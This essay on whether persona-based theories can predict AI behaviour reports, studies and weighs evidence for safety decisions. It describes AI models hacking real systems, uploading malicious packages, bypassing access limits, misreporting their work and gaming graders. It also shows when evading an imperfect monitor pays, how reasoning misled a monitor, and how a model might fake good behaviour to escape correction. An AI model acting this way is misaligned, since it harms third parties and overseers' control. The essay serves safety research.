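Marks and colleagues concede that agency can arise without any persona. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, so their play can't come from a character in human text. Assistants start from human text, but developers now train them with far more reinforcement learning than before. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an introductory essay on alignment, suggests that current models are mostly nice partly because they began by imitating human reasoning, and that this influence may fade as reinforcement learning continues.

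In the essay's toy example, a system learns to predict which answers human raters will reward. Honesty predicts reward fairly well, because raters punish the falsehoods they notice. Agreement with what the rater already believes is about equally simple and predicts reward better, because it also works when the rater is mistaken. Training should therefore favour telling raters what they believe. The problem is probably less severe for language models because, unlike the system in the example, they have a human-like starting point.

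Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies similar reasoning to AI agents that break safety rules. An agent gets a reward for completing its mission and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. In a simple version, let the reward be 1 and the penalty $k$. Let $p_v$ and $p_r$ be the chances of success when the agent violates the rules and when it respects them, and let $d$ be the chance that the monitor catches a violation. Violations earn more reward on average when

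$$p_v - p_r > d\,k$$

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, breaking the rules raises the chance of success from 20% to 90%, and the penalty for getting caught is 3. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, the expected penalty of 0.9 exceeds the expected gain of 0.7, so training favours obedience. If a more capable agent gets caught only 20% of the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.6 and training favours violations. A smooth improvement in the agent's skill at avoiding detection can therefore switch which behaviour earns the most reward.

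Baum's analysis is the closest thing in the debate to measuring vapour pressure, because developers can estimate all four quantities on the models they have, and it makes no reference to character. So far, though, it is also an accommodation, because Baum offers it to explain an incident that had already happened, in which an OpenAI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

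Agents may also learn to care about the grader itself. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, which is getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A simple game-playing program can reward hack without any concept of reward, while a reward-seeking model might refuse to cheat only because it expects the grader to notice. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that reason explicitly about fooling the grader and sometimes mention an instruction not to cheat before ignoring it.

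A persona account could treat reward-seeking as another persona, since students who write whatever the examiner wants to read are familiar characters. But explaining misbehavior by a dishonest persona and explaining it by reward-seeking lead to different predictions when nobody is grading. A dishonest character should still misbehave, while a reward-seeker has no particular reason to.

The evidence on this is mixed. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Anthropic researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming environments. As soon as it learned to cheat, it began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research. Inoculation prompting largely prevented this wider misbehaviour, as PSM would predict. But another large model, trained on tasks its developers knew it could cheat on, took harmful actions in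 pursuit of reward and behaved well in tests without a clear grader. If stronger models mostly behave like the second one, their personas will explain less of what they do.

### Why personas might last

Commenters on the essay about superintelligence raise a good objection to the idea of a sudden break. Developers alternate between training for character and training for ability, and the model grows a little at a time. One commenter doubts that it will ever notice it has become superintelligent and start guessing how a superintelligence would behave. On this view, the traits developers have been reinforcing mostly persist, and the danger is that they were the wrong traits. A model that only displays virtue, or that hides its resentment of its work, might behave well until it has enough power to stop pretending.

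Marks and colleagues suggest that training would keep using personas because adapting an existing mechanism is simpler than building a new one. A model that can simulate many people pursuing many goals already has a flexible way to produce goal-directed behaviour. They compare this reuse to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Post-training also mostly rewards behaviour that a helpful and knowledgeable person could plausibly show in a conversation, so a persona fits it well.

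This argument could fail if personas come to matter less. That should happen when developers train models on tasks that no human-like character fits, such as interpreting data from industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. It should also happen if post-training teaches many new abilities instead of drawing out old ones. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether post-training does this. Language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in one study, but small models in another appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

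They also report that PSM did not seem to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, even though developers greatly expanded post-training that year. This impression is relevant because it comes from people who work with the models every day, but nobody had recorded how well PSM predicted behaviour at the start of the year, so there is no baseline to check it against.

### Tests across size and further training

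The experiments cover much smaller increases in capability than the arguments do. The models in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues differ in size by a factor of two, and even within that range their formula worked better for some held-out models than for others. The rate of emergent misalignment rose from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-4.1, which might suggest that stronger models are more susceptible. Yet Gemma-4-31B, one of the newest models in the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, resisted most of the effects, which is the opposite of what one would expect by extrapolating from the two OpenAI models.

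*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) compares models within the same family and finds that larger ones generally perform more consistently when a prompt assigns them different personas. This has at least two possible explanations. The trained Assistant may have become more robust, which would support a persona account, or performance may have come to depend less on any persona. Measuring values as well as task scores would help distinguish between these explanations.

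*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that devised training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had practised on. This is encouraging evidence that developers can apply the same methods to a larger model, but it doesn't show that a good character survives as one model grows. The argument about fading human influence concerns whether such improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which the team did not test, according to Anthropic's summary of the work.

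The most useful evidence on heavier reinforcement learning comes from an investigation of biased reasoning that Anthropic published in September 2026. A model's reasoning is biased in this sense when it interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task. The researchers ran each model through 12 scenarios five times and had another model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning and 1.7 late in it, so more training evidently doesn't have to make a model worse.

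The kind of training seems to matter more than the amount. Anthropic compared two ways of continuing training from the same checkpoint of Claude Mythos 5. One included more environments designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure.

| Version of Claude Mythos 5 | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Partway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 |
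| Continued with more alignment environments | 2.8 |
| Continued as in the released model | 4.1 |

PSM suggests a reason for the difference. An assistant that accepts failure at a legitimate obstacle is probably careful and honest, so rewarding that behaviour should favour a careful and honest character in other situations too. But we would also expect the difference if the model had simply learned to stop at obstacles. Anthropic had used a few early versions of these environments to train one version of Mythos 5 but released another version trained without them, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now considers that decision a mistake. At the time, it had little evidence that the environments would help and wasn't confident that it could predict their side effects. A persona account that could have predicted them would have been very valuable.

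### Did anyone forecast the failures of 2026?

The September investigation followed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In each case, Anthropic was testing a model's hacking skills in an exercise that was supposed to have no internet access, but an error had left it connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described the environment as a simulation.

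Anthropic at first accepted that explanation, but later experiments made it doubtful. When researchers reran the model from points in the middle of the incident and strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, it usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to identify a real system. Of the other models, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission, while an internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real.

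Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further, milder cases. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

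*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to push ahead without asking permission. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

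eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1, was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, although its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Behaviour therefore improved with GPT-6 Astra and then deteriorated with GPT-6.1. Neither a simple rule that stronger models behave worse nor one that they behave better would have predicted both changes.

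No persona account seems to have forecast any of these failures. Marks and colleagues came closest in February 2026, when they stated a general expectation that dangerous AI behaviour would look familiar to humans and arise from traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment. Biased reasoning and recklessness are familiar human faults, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned tasks, which gives the expectation some support. But neither fault is among the four traits they named, and "familiar to humans" covers so many faults that the prediction could hardly have failed.

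Secrecy is partly to blame. Applying PSM's rule requires the prompts and answers that a model learned from, and outsiders don't have these for GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's researchers have them for Claude, and they found a possible clue. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly, that the website or application was simulated.

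It isn't obvious what PSM would have predicted from those episodes. Harm in a simulation implies little about the Assistant's character and shouldn't spread if it is like playing a bully in a school play, but it implies quite a lot if the Assistant is looking for an excuse. Someone using PSM would have had to choose between these readings before the incidents, and nobody appears to have done so. Baum's incentive analysis offers an explanation of biased reasoning that doesn't rely on characters, but it appeared in December, after the incidents were known.

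Anthropic says its checks before release didn't reveal misalignment this severe either, and that it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated and had no permitted solution. A persona account would have been most useful here, by suggesting which untested situation to worry about.

### A ladder test

Researchers could give persona accounts a fair chance by having them forecast one new generation of models after another. A ladder test would work like this:

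1. Before training a new model, the developer gives forecasters a description of the planned training data and rewards, along with test results for all its earlier models.
2. Forecasters who use a persona account register a number and a range for each behaviour, with their reasons. Others do the same using incentives, past trends or no theory at all.
3. An independent group tests the finished model. It writes some of the tests in advance and keeps others secret until the forecasts are in.
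4. Everyone publishes their scores, revises their account if necessary, and registers forecasts for the next, stronger model.

The second step needs rival forecasts for comparison, because a persona forecast could succeed just by assuming that little will change. The biased-reasoning scores show how this might work. Mythos Preview averaged 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4.0 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Predicting that each model would match the previous one's score would have been wrong by 1.6 points and then by 2.4, an average error of 2.0. A forecaster who knew about the missing alignment environments and understood what they did could probably have achieved a smaller error.

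This example also shows why it matters when researchers write the tests. Anthropic designed these scenarios after the incidents and chose ones that brought out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other models, so the results may exaggerate how unusual Mythos 5 was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now says that some of its alignment tests came after training. It also warns that finding no failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

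Forecasts should cover the model's internal state as well as its behaviour. Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant's traits to remain visible in representations that the model learned in pre-training. A persona account could therefore forecast how strongly a persona vector for deception will activate in the next model, and how much of the change in behaviour it will explain. If that share fell from one generation to the next, it would be an early sign that something other than the persona was gaining influence over the model's behaviour.

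Some serious failures are too rare to show up in a normal test. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a method for forecasting, from limited test data, whether a risk will occur after release. The method extrapolates from a few uses of a model to many. A ladder test would need to do this and also extrapolate from one model to the next.

Even if a persona account passes many tests in a row, its chance of failing the next one could still be substantial. If each step had the same independent chance $q$ of breaking the account, the chance of passing ten steps in a row would be $(1-q)^{10}$, which is about 5% when $q$ is 26%. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten successes therefore can't rule out a one-in-four chance of failure at the next step, and five can't rule out a 45% chance. Successful numerical forecasts would justify more confidence, but developers release too few generations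 of models for the record to be very long.

The calculation also assumes that the steps are alike. The step to a model that could escape correction is different, since no earlier model had that option and nobody can safely test it. A model that hides its resentment, as in the commenter's example, would pass every behavioural test until then. Internal measurements might expose it, but stronger models may interfere with the tools researchers use to study them. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was a simulation. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when that reasoning was removed.

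If a persona account passed the test, developers would have good grounds for using it on the next model of a similar kind, with similar training and no new way to escape control. To rely on it beyond that, they would need evidence that the account had correctly predicted a change of mechanism somewhere on the ladder. For example, it might have predicted the amount or type of reinforcement learning at which a model would stop acting like a character and start acting for its grader. Developers could look for such a change by training small models with more and more reinforcement learning on tasks that no human-like character fits.

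## Which demands are reasonable for a science of trained networks

It is reasonable to demand something of a theory if a science of its subject could supply it and people would be worse off without it. Of the four demands, extrapolation to an AI that could escape correction is the hardest to supply and the one people most need. Researchers who study the mathematics of deep learning have written down what they want from their own theories. Their criteria are a useful comparison because most of their work has nothing to do with personas.

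### What theorists of deep learning ask of themselves

In April 2026, fourteen of these researchers argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) that a science of how networks change during training is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, after the branches of physics it resembles, and list seven properties it should have.

| Desideratum | What learning mechanics should do | Closest of the four demands |
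|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Start from a first-principles description of training, and eventually explain its own working assumptions | None |
| Mathematical | Make unambiguous quantitative statements | Advance quantitative predictions |
| Predictive | Make claims that simple, repeatable measurements support | Advance quantitative predictions |
| Comprehensive | Cover training, internal representations and final weights in one picture, without trying to describe everything | None |
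| Intuitive | Offer simple insight in preference to technical complexity | None |
| Useful | Support engineering, including dataset design and AI safety | Guidance for interventions |
| Humble | Be explicit about what it can't describe | Stated domain of validity |

Humility, the demand that a theory state its domain, matters most here because Simon and colleagues ask for it explicitly, while the theory-first camp only implies it. They point out that every physical theory breaks down somewhere, and that physicists teach those limits along with the theory so that people can use it reliably.

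The theory-first camp asks for less than the seven desiderata in some ways. A persona account could satisfy all four demands without being comprehensive, intuitive, or derived from the equations of training. But the camp also wants predictions fixed before the result is known, which the desiderata don't require. *Quick paper review*, a response on the Alignment Forum, complains that learning mechanics has mostly explained phenomena researchers already knew about.

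None of the seven covers extrapolation to untested capability. The closest thing in learning mechanics is a method for choosing training settings. Normally, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider. Theorists worked out how to rescale a network's settings so that the best learning rate stays nearly constant, which lets developers tune a small network and use the same rate for a much larger one. The method both guides an intervention and extrapolates to larger networks. The review counts it as the field's main practical success, but adds that people can find the same rules by experiment or with toy models. A learning rate is also much simpler to carry over than a set of values.

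### How much theorists can derive

Learning mechanics does have at least one number that comes from theory. Training moves a network's parameters downhill on a surface whose height is the error. Near the bottom of a valley, the height is roughly $\frac{1}{2}sx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the bottom and $s$ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $x$ with

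$$x - \eta s x = (1 - \eta s)\,x$$

If $s$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the multiplier is below −1, and each step lands further up the opposite side of the valley. So training shouldn't be able to settle where the curvature is above $2/\eta$, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. In experiments that use the whole dataset at every step, the curvature typically rises until it reaches $2/\eta$ and then hovers at or just above it. It took further work to explain why training doesn't diverge at that point.

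The best-known numbers in the field are the exponents of scaling laws, and according to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict them from the data and the architecture. OpenAI still forecast GPT-4's loss accurately, using exponents fitted to smaller models. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary by a researcher in the area, favors deriving the exponents mainly because success would suggest that theorists had found the right concepts. I think persona accounts should predict numbers in advance, but it would be unreasonable to insist that their constants come from theory when the most successful forecasts in deep learning don't meet that standard.

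Fine-tuning may turn out to be easier to derive than pre-training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to a "linearized" regime during fine-tuning, in which the output changes almost in proportion to the change in parameters. Let $f(x)$ be the log-odds that a model answers question $x$ unsafely, and let $\nabla f(x)$ be the list of how sensitive $f(x)$ is to each parameter. The overlap between two questions is

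$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')$$

If training on $x$ alone raises $f(x)$ by some amount, it raises $f(x')$ by $K(x,x')/K(x,x)$ times that amount. Suppose a medical question has an overlap $K$ of 10 with itself and 6 with a question about power tools. Training that raises the log-odds of unsafe medical advice by 2 should then raise the log-odds of unsafe advice about power tools by 1.2. Researchers could calculate this before any fine-tuning. The calculation would be a step towards deriving the slopes that Mukherjee and colleagues had to fit, although it doesn't use characters. It would also fail wherever fine-tuning substantially changes the features a network uses, because linearized models can't represent such changes.

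Fully deriving a persona account is a much more distant prospect. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks, to biology. They assign a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology, and cite Betley and colleagues as their example of research on personality. They think learning mechanics alone is too low-level to answer questions about meaning. Nobody can write a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs using the brightness of each pixel, which is why people train networks to do it.

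*Thoughts on learning mechanics* points out that deep learning is in one way the reverse of physics, since researchers already know the lowest-level rules exactly but lack a way to deal with the complexity. That is a reason to want theories at several levels, and it makes a theory of character as legitimate as one of parameters. *Quick paper review* says learning mechanics doesn't aim to explain the algorithms inside any particular network, so it couldn't serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one.

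Some members of the theory-first camp don't insist on elegance either. One commenter on Soares's *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* compares machine learning to ancient cooking and medicine, and complains that researchers can't predict, even inelegantly, how particular systems do what they do. A persona account that predicted well would resolve that complaint even without a derivation.

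### Averages and worst cases

Learning mechanics has good reason to favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. Traditional guarantees in learning theory often had to cover every possible dataset, including ones with random labels. Networks can memorise random labels, as a commenter on *Quick paper review* recalls, but this doesn't help them with new examples. A guarantee that covers such data therefore implies very little about what networks learn from real data.

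Safety researchers worry about a different worst case, the worst input a finished model might receive. Let $f(x)$ now be 1 if a model does something catastrophic on input $x$, and 0 otherwise. An average-case standard limits the mean of $f(x)$ in ordinary use, and a worst-case standard requires $f(x)$ to be 0 for every possible input. Persona accounts cannot guarantee that a model meets the worst-case standard, because meaningless strings of characters can make models comply with harmful requests. But a low average is not enough, because a model that caused a catastrophe once in a million conversations would show no catastrophes in almost any test.

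Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and they accept this to keep the theory simple. That is reasonable for most engineering, but in alignment the case that matters may be a prompt handcrafted by an attacker.

Carlsmith offers a standard between these two. An AI doesn't have to be safe on every dangerous input, only on those it will in fact encounter. If it encounters $N$ of them and has an independent chance $p$ of a catastrophic response to each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

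$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 10,000 dangerous inputs and 63% over a million. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by making the AI more reliable or by restricting its access and powers so that it encounters fewer dangerous inputs. The second option, which Carlsmith calls option control, eases the demands on any theory of the AI's character.

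### How two other sciences manage

Another commenter on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* says the main question is whether people can trust complex systems whose mechanisms they can't fully verify. People routinely trust such systems when they take medicines that nobody fully understands, and they increasingly rely on weather forecasts from AI.

Traditional weather forecasting rests largely on first principles, because its models solve the equations of physics, with approximations for things like small clouds. Newer AI models learn from records of past weather instead, and they now often do better on average. Either kind can give a probability for a particular place and time. Forecasters also measure how accuracy falls with each extra day, state their limits clearly, and rarely claim to predict a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead.

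*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models that produce a range of possible outcomes with the leading European physics-based system. The AI models predicted extreme heat better in every region and at every lead time considered, and they missed fewer record-breaking events. Such events should be hard for a model trained on the past to predict, because a record-breaking heatwave is hotter than anything in the local records. Several earlier studies had found that physics-based models predicted these extremes better.

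Wessel and colleagues blame much of the earlier result on how researchers scored the forecasts. Suppose there is a 90% chance that tomorrow will reach 35°C and a 10% chance that it will reach 42°C, in a place where the record is 40°C. A model that must give one number, and is trained to minimize average squared error, will give 35.7°C. If the temperature then reaches 42°C, the model will seem to have missed the possibility of a record, while one that gave a 10% chance of a record will have given the correct probability. The same mistake is easy to make when scoring persona accounts. A forecast that a new model will deceive users in 2% of tests doesn't show whether the forecaster was sure of 2% or saw a small chance of 40%.

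So a science can predict unprecedented events without deriving its predictions from first principles. But the comparison is limited, because a record heatwave is usually only slightly hotter than earlier ones, the same physics produces it, and forecasters have many records to check their predictions against. None of this is true of a model that can escape correction for the first time.

Pharmacology is a closer match for persona accounts. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed explanation of how it works. Pharmacologists often describe the effect $E$ of a drug at concentration $C$ with a curve like

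$$E = \frac{E_{\max}\,C}{EC_{50} + C}$$

Here $E_{\max}$ is the largest effect the drug can have, and $EC_{50}$ is the concentration that produces half of it. Three times that concentration produces 75% of the largest effect. Researchers fit both constants by experiment, separately for each drug, much as Mukherjee and colleagues fit a line for each pair of subjects. The drug's label lists the approved uses and doses, the people who shouldn't take it and the medicines it interacts with. This gives the people who have to act on it a domain of validity, and developers could write one for a trained network too. Of the four demands, stating a domain of validity is the easiest to meet and the one I'd be least willing to drop.

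A simple rule also describes which harms a drug trial can't rule out. If $n$ patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the 95% upper limit on that harm's rate is about $3/n$. A trial of 3,000 people can therefore rule out harms that affect more than about one in 1,000. Rarer harms may appear only after approval, when regulators collect reports from doctors and add warnings or withdraw the drug. Finding rarer harms after approval works because the harm to each patient is limited and the authorities have time to respond.

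Extrapolation has failed in pharmacology too. In March 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy volunteers an antibody called TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Later research found that some of the monkeys' immune cells lacked the antibody's target, which is present on the same cells in humans. The safety margin didn't protect the volunteers because the drug acted through a mechanism that the monkeys didn't share. Researchers now usually give a new drug of this sort to one volunteer and wait before dosing the others, and they choose the starting dose partly by estimating the smallest amount that should have an effect.

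AI developers could copy much of this, with small releases, monitoring and the ability to withdraw a model. But unlike a drug, a model might behave well during testing in order to be released, so developers can't rely on its cooperation. Carlsmith notes that very few sciences have to deal with a subject that is trying to make the researchers wrong.

### The standard depends on the decision

In weather forecasting, a precaution that costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$ is considered worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds $C/L$. Suppose filtering a dataset takes one day and retraining a model that turns out badly takes ten. A developer should then filter whenever the chance of a bad outcome is above 10%. A forecaster as imprecise as the one in *Alignment Forecasting* could be useful, because for many datasets that chance will be well above or well below 10%.

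Now suppose regulators must decide whether to permit a far stronger model, and they judge a catastrophe to be 100,000 times as bad as a delay. The threshold falls to one in 100,000. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that the risk is that low would take about 300,000 relevant cases without a failure. The final test in *Alignment Forecasting* had 426 questions, so even a perfect score could only have ruled out error rates above about 0.7%. The cases would also have to resemble the dangerous situation, and no number of safe tests can guarantee that.

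| Decision | If the forecast is wrong | What a persona account would need |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing next month's training data | The developer retrains the model | Forecasts that beat the base rate |
| Releasing a model much like the last one | Users suffer some harm before the developer withdraws it | Calibrated probabilities and a domain that others can check |
| Permitting a far stronger model | Nobody may be able to correct it | Successful extrapolation, including across a change of mechanism, and evidence that the model isn't faking |

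Varying the standard in this way seems right, but the rows aren't independent. Anthropic's decision to leave out some of Mythos 5's alignment environments looked like a choice about training data, and it may have contributed to a model that broke into real systems. A developer who applies the lenient standard to many small decisions can end up with a model that needed the strict standard. One remedy is to set the standard by the finished model's most dangerous use.

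### Two arguments from Carlsmith

Carlsmith has made both the demanding case and the lenient one. The demanding case starts from "generalization without room for mistakes", the problem that developers must rely on good behaviour in situations they can't safely test. Carlsmith lists several things that make it harder:

- Developers may be unable to judge whether an AI behaved well, for instance if its work is too complicated for them to follow.
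- They may recognise good behaviour but fail to produce it reliably, as still happens with jailbreaks.
- Some inputs are safe but unavailable. Nobody can observe how an AI would react to proof that someone had cured cancer.
- The AI may deliberately mislead its testers.
- Its reasoning may be too opaque to check.

Developers also have fewer safe ways to test more capable AIs. If an AI is good enough at manipulating people, even talking to it could be dangerous. Carlsmith concludes that developers need a mature science of how AIs generalise, based on both behaviour and internal measurements. He thinks such a science could tolerate far fewer mistakes about deception than about other behaviour, since an AI that sometimes cheats, for example, won't necessarily try to take over.

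The lenient case is a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AIs to have strange motives that lead to disaster. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) accepts that the motives may well be strange but doubts that disaster follows. He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, but spoke only for himself.

In Carlsmith's example, one AI cares about honesty, and another cares about "schmonesty", an odd concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI will eventually do something unexpected. This is catastrophic only if the AI actually meets a situation where the two concepts differ, and the difference leads it to seize power. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which can misread doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person but still recognise most new photographs of cats.

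How exact an AI's concept needs to be depends on what the AI does with it. Recognising cats requires a less exact idea of a cat than creating the most catlike image possible, because extreme optimisation magnifies every flaw in the idea. Carlsmith therefore thinks it would be very hard to build an AI that people could trust to remake the world according to its own values. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power only has to recognise the actions it should refuse. There are well-known arguments that slightly wrong values lead to terrible outcomes under extreme optimisation, but Carlsmith has seen no comparable argument that slightly wrong refusals lead to catastrophe.

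If he is right, a persona account could leave much of the Assistant's character uncertain, as long as it predicted whether the Assistant would refuse a chance to take control. But an AI with an ambitious goal may look for a way around its refusals. An assistant that won't lie might still find an honest route to power, or it might decide that one lie is worth it. The theory would therefore have to predict how well refusals hold up under pressure. Researchers could begin to test this safely by forecasting how large a reward it would take for a model to break a minor rule, then offering the model larger and larger rewards to check the forecast.

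Carlsmith also suggests dividing up the extrapolation. Developers could increase an AI's capability only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more important work. A theory would then have to predict how one AI's behavior carries over from safe situations to dangerous ones, but not how greater intelligence changes its character. This makes the demand for extrapolation considerably more reasonable for AIs of intermediate ability. This approach stops helping once an AI is too dangerous to test at all.

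The two arguments are compatible because the lenient one is about how much a theory has to predict, and the demanding one is about how reliable its predictions must be. Carlsmith himself says that reliability standards should be radically higher for an AI that might destroy the world than for an image classifier. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives, and wants developers to find a better approach as soon as they can.

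### If no theory could meet the standard

If no theory could ever justify enough confidence in the first AI able to escape correction, a defender of persona accounts might object that the demand for extrapolation is an argument against building that AI rather than a criterion for theories. They might add that it is unfair to fault a theory for failing to do the impossible.

The objection is correct about comparing theories. If persona accounts, incentive analyses and learning mechanics would all fail the demand, then failing it is no reason to prefer one over another. Forecasts from one generation of models to the next are a better basis for comparison, since some theories can make them more accurately than others.

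But people also use theories to make decisions, and for that purpose an impossible standard can still be the right one. Seismologists can't predict the day of an earthquake. That doesn't make them bad scientists, and no rival theory can do it either. Yet engineers who want to build a nuclear power station near a fault still need to know that it will survive. If seismologists can't give them enough confidence, the engineers have to strengthen the design or build somewhere else rather than lower the safety requirement.

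No one has shown that the standard is impossible to meet, either. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues still think a mathematical science of alignment is worth pursuing, while in the comments on *Quick paper review*, its author asks why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation of large models exists. Both positions are reasonable, and present evidence doesn't settle which is right. Whether the standard can be met also depends on how much risk people will accept. Evidence that could never justify a limit of one in 100,000 might justify a limit of one in 100, and theorists have no special authority to choose between those figures.

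A persona account that fails the standard doesn't automatically rule out building the AI. Developers might restrict the AI's powers so thoroughly that its character matters much less, or a government might decide that waiting is riskier. In those cases, the persona account no longer justifies going ahead, and the developer should present evidence for whatever does. A regulator could refuse a licence while agreeing that the persona account in the application is the best available theory of AI character.
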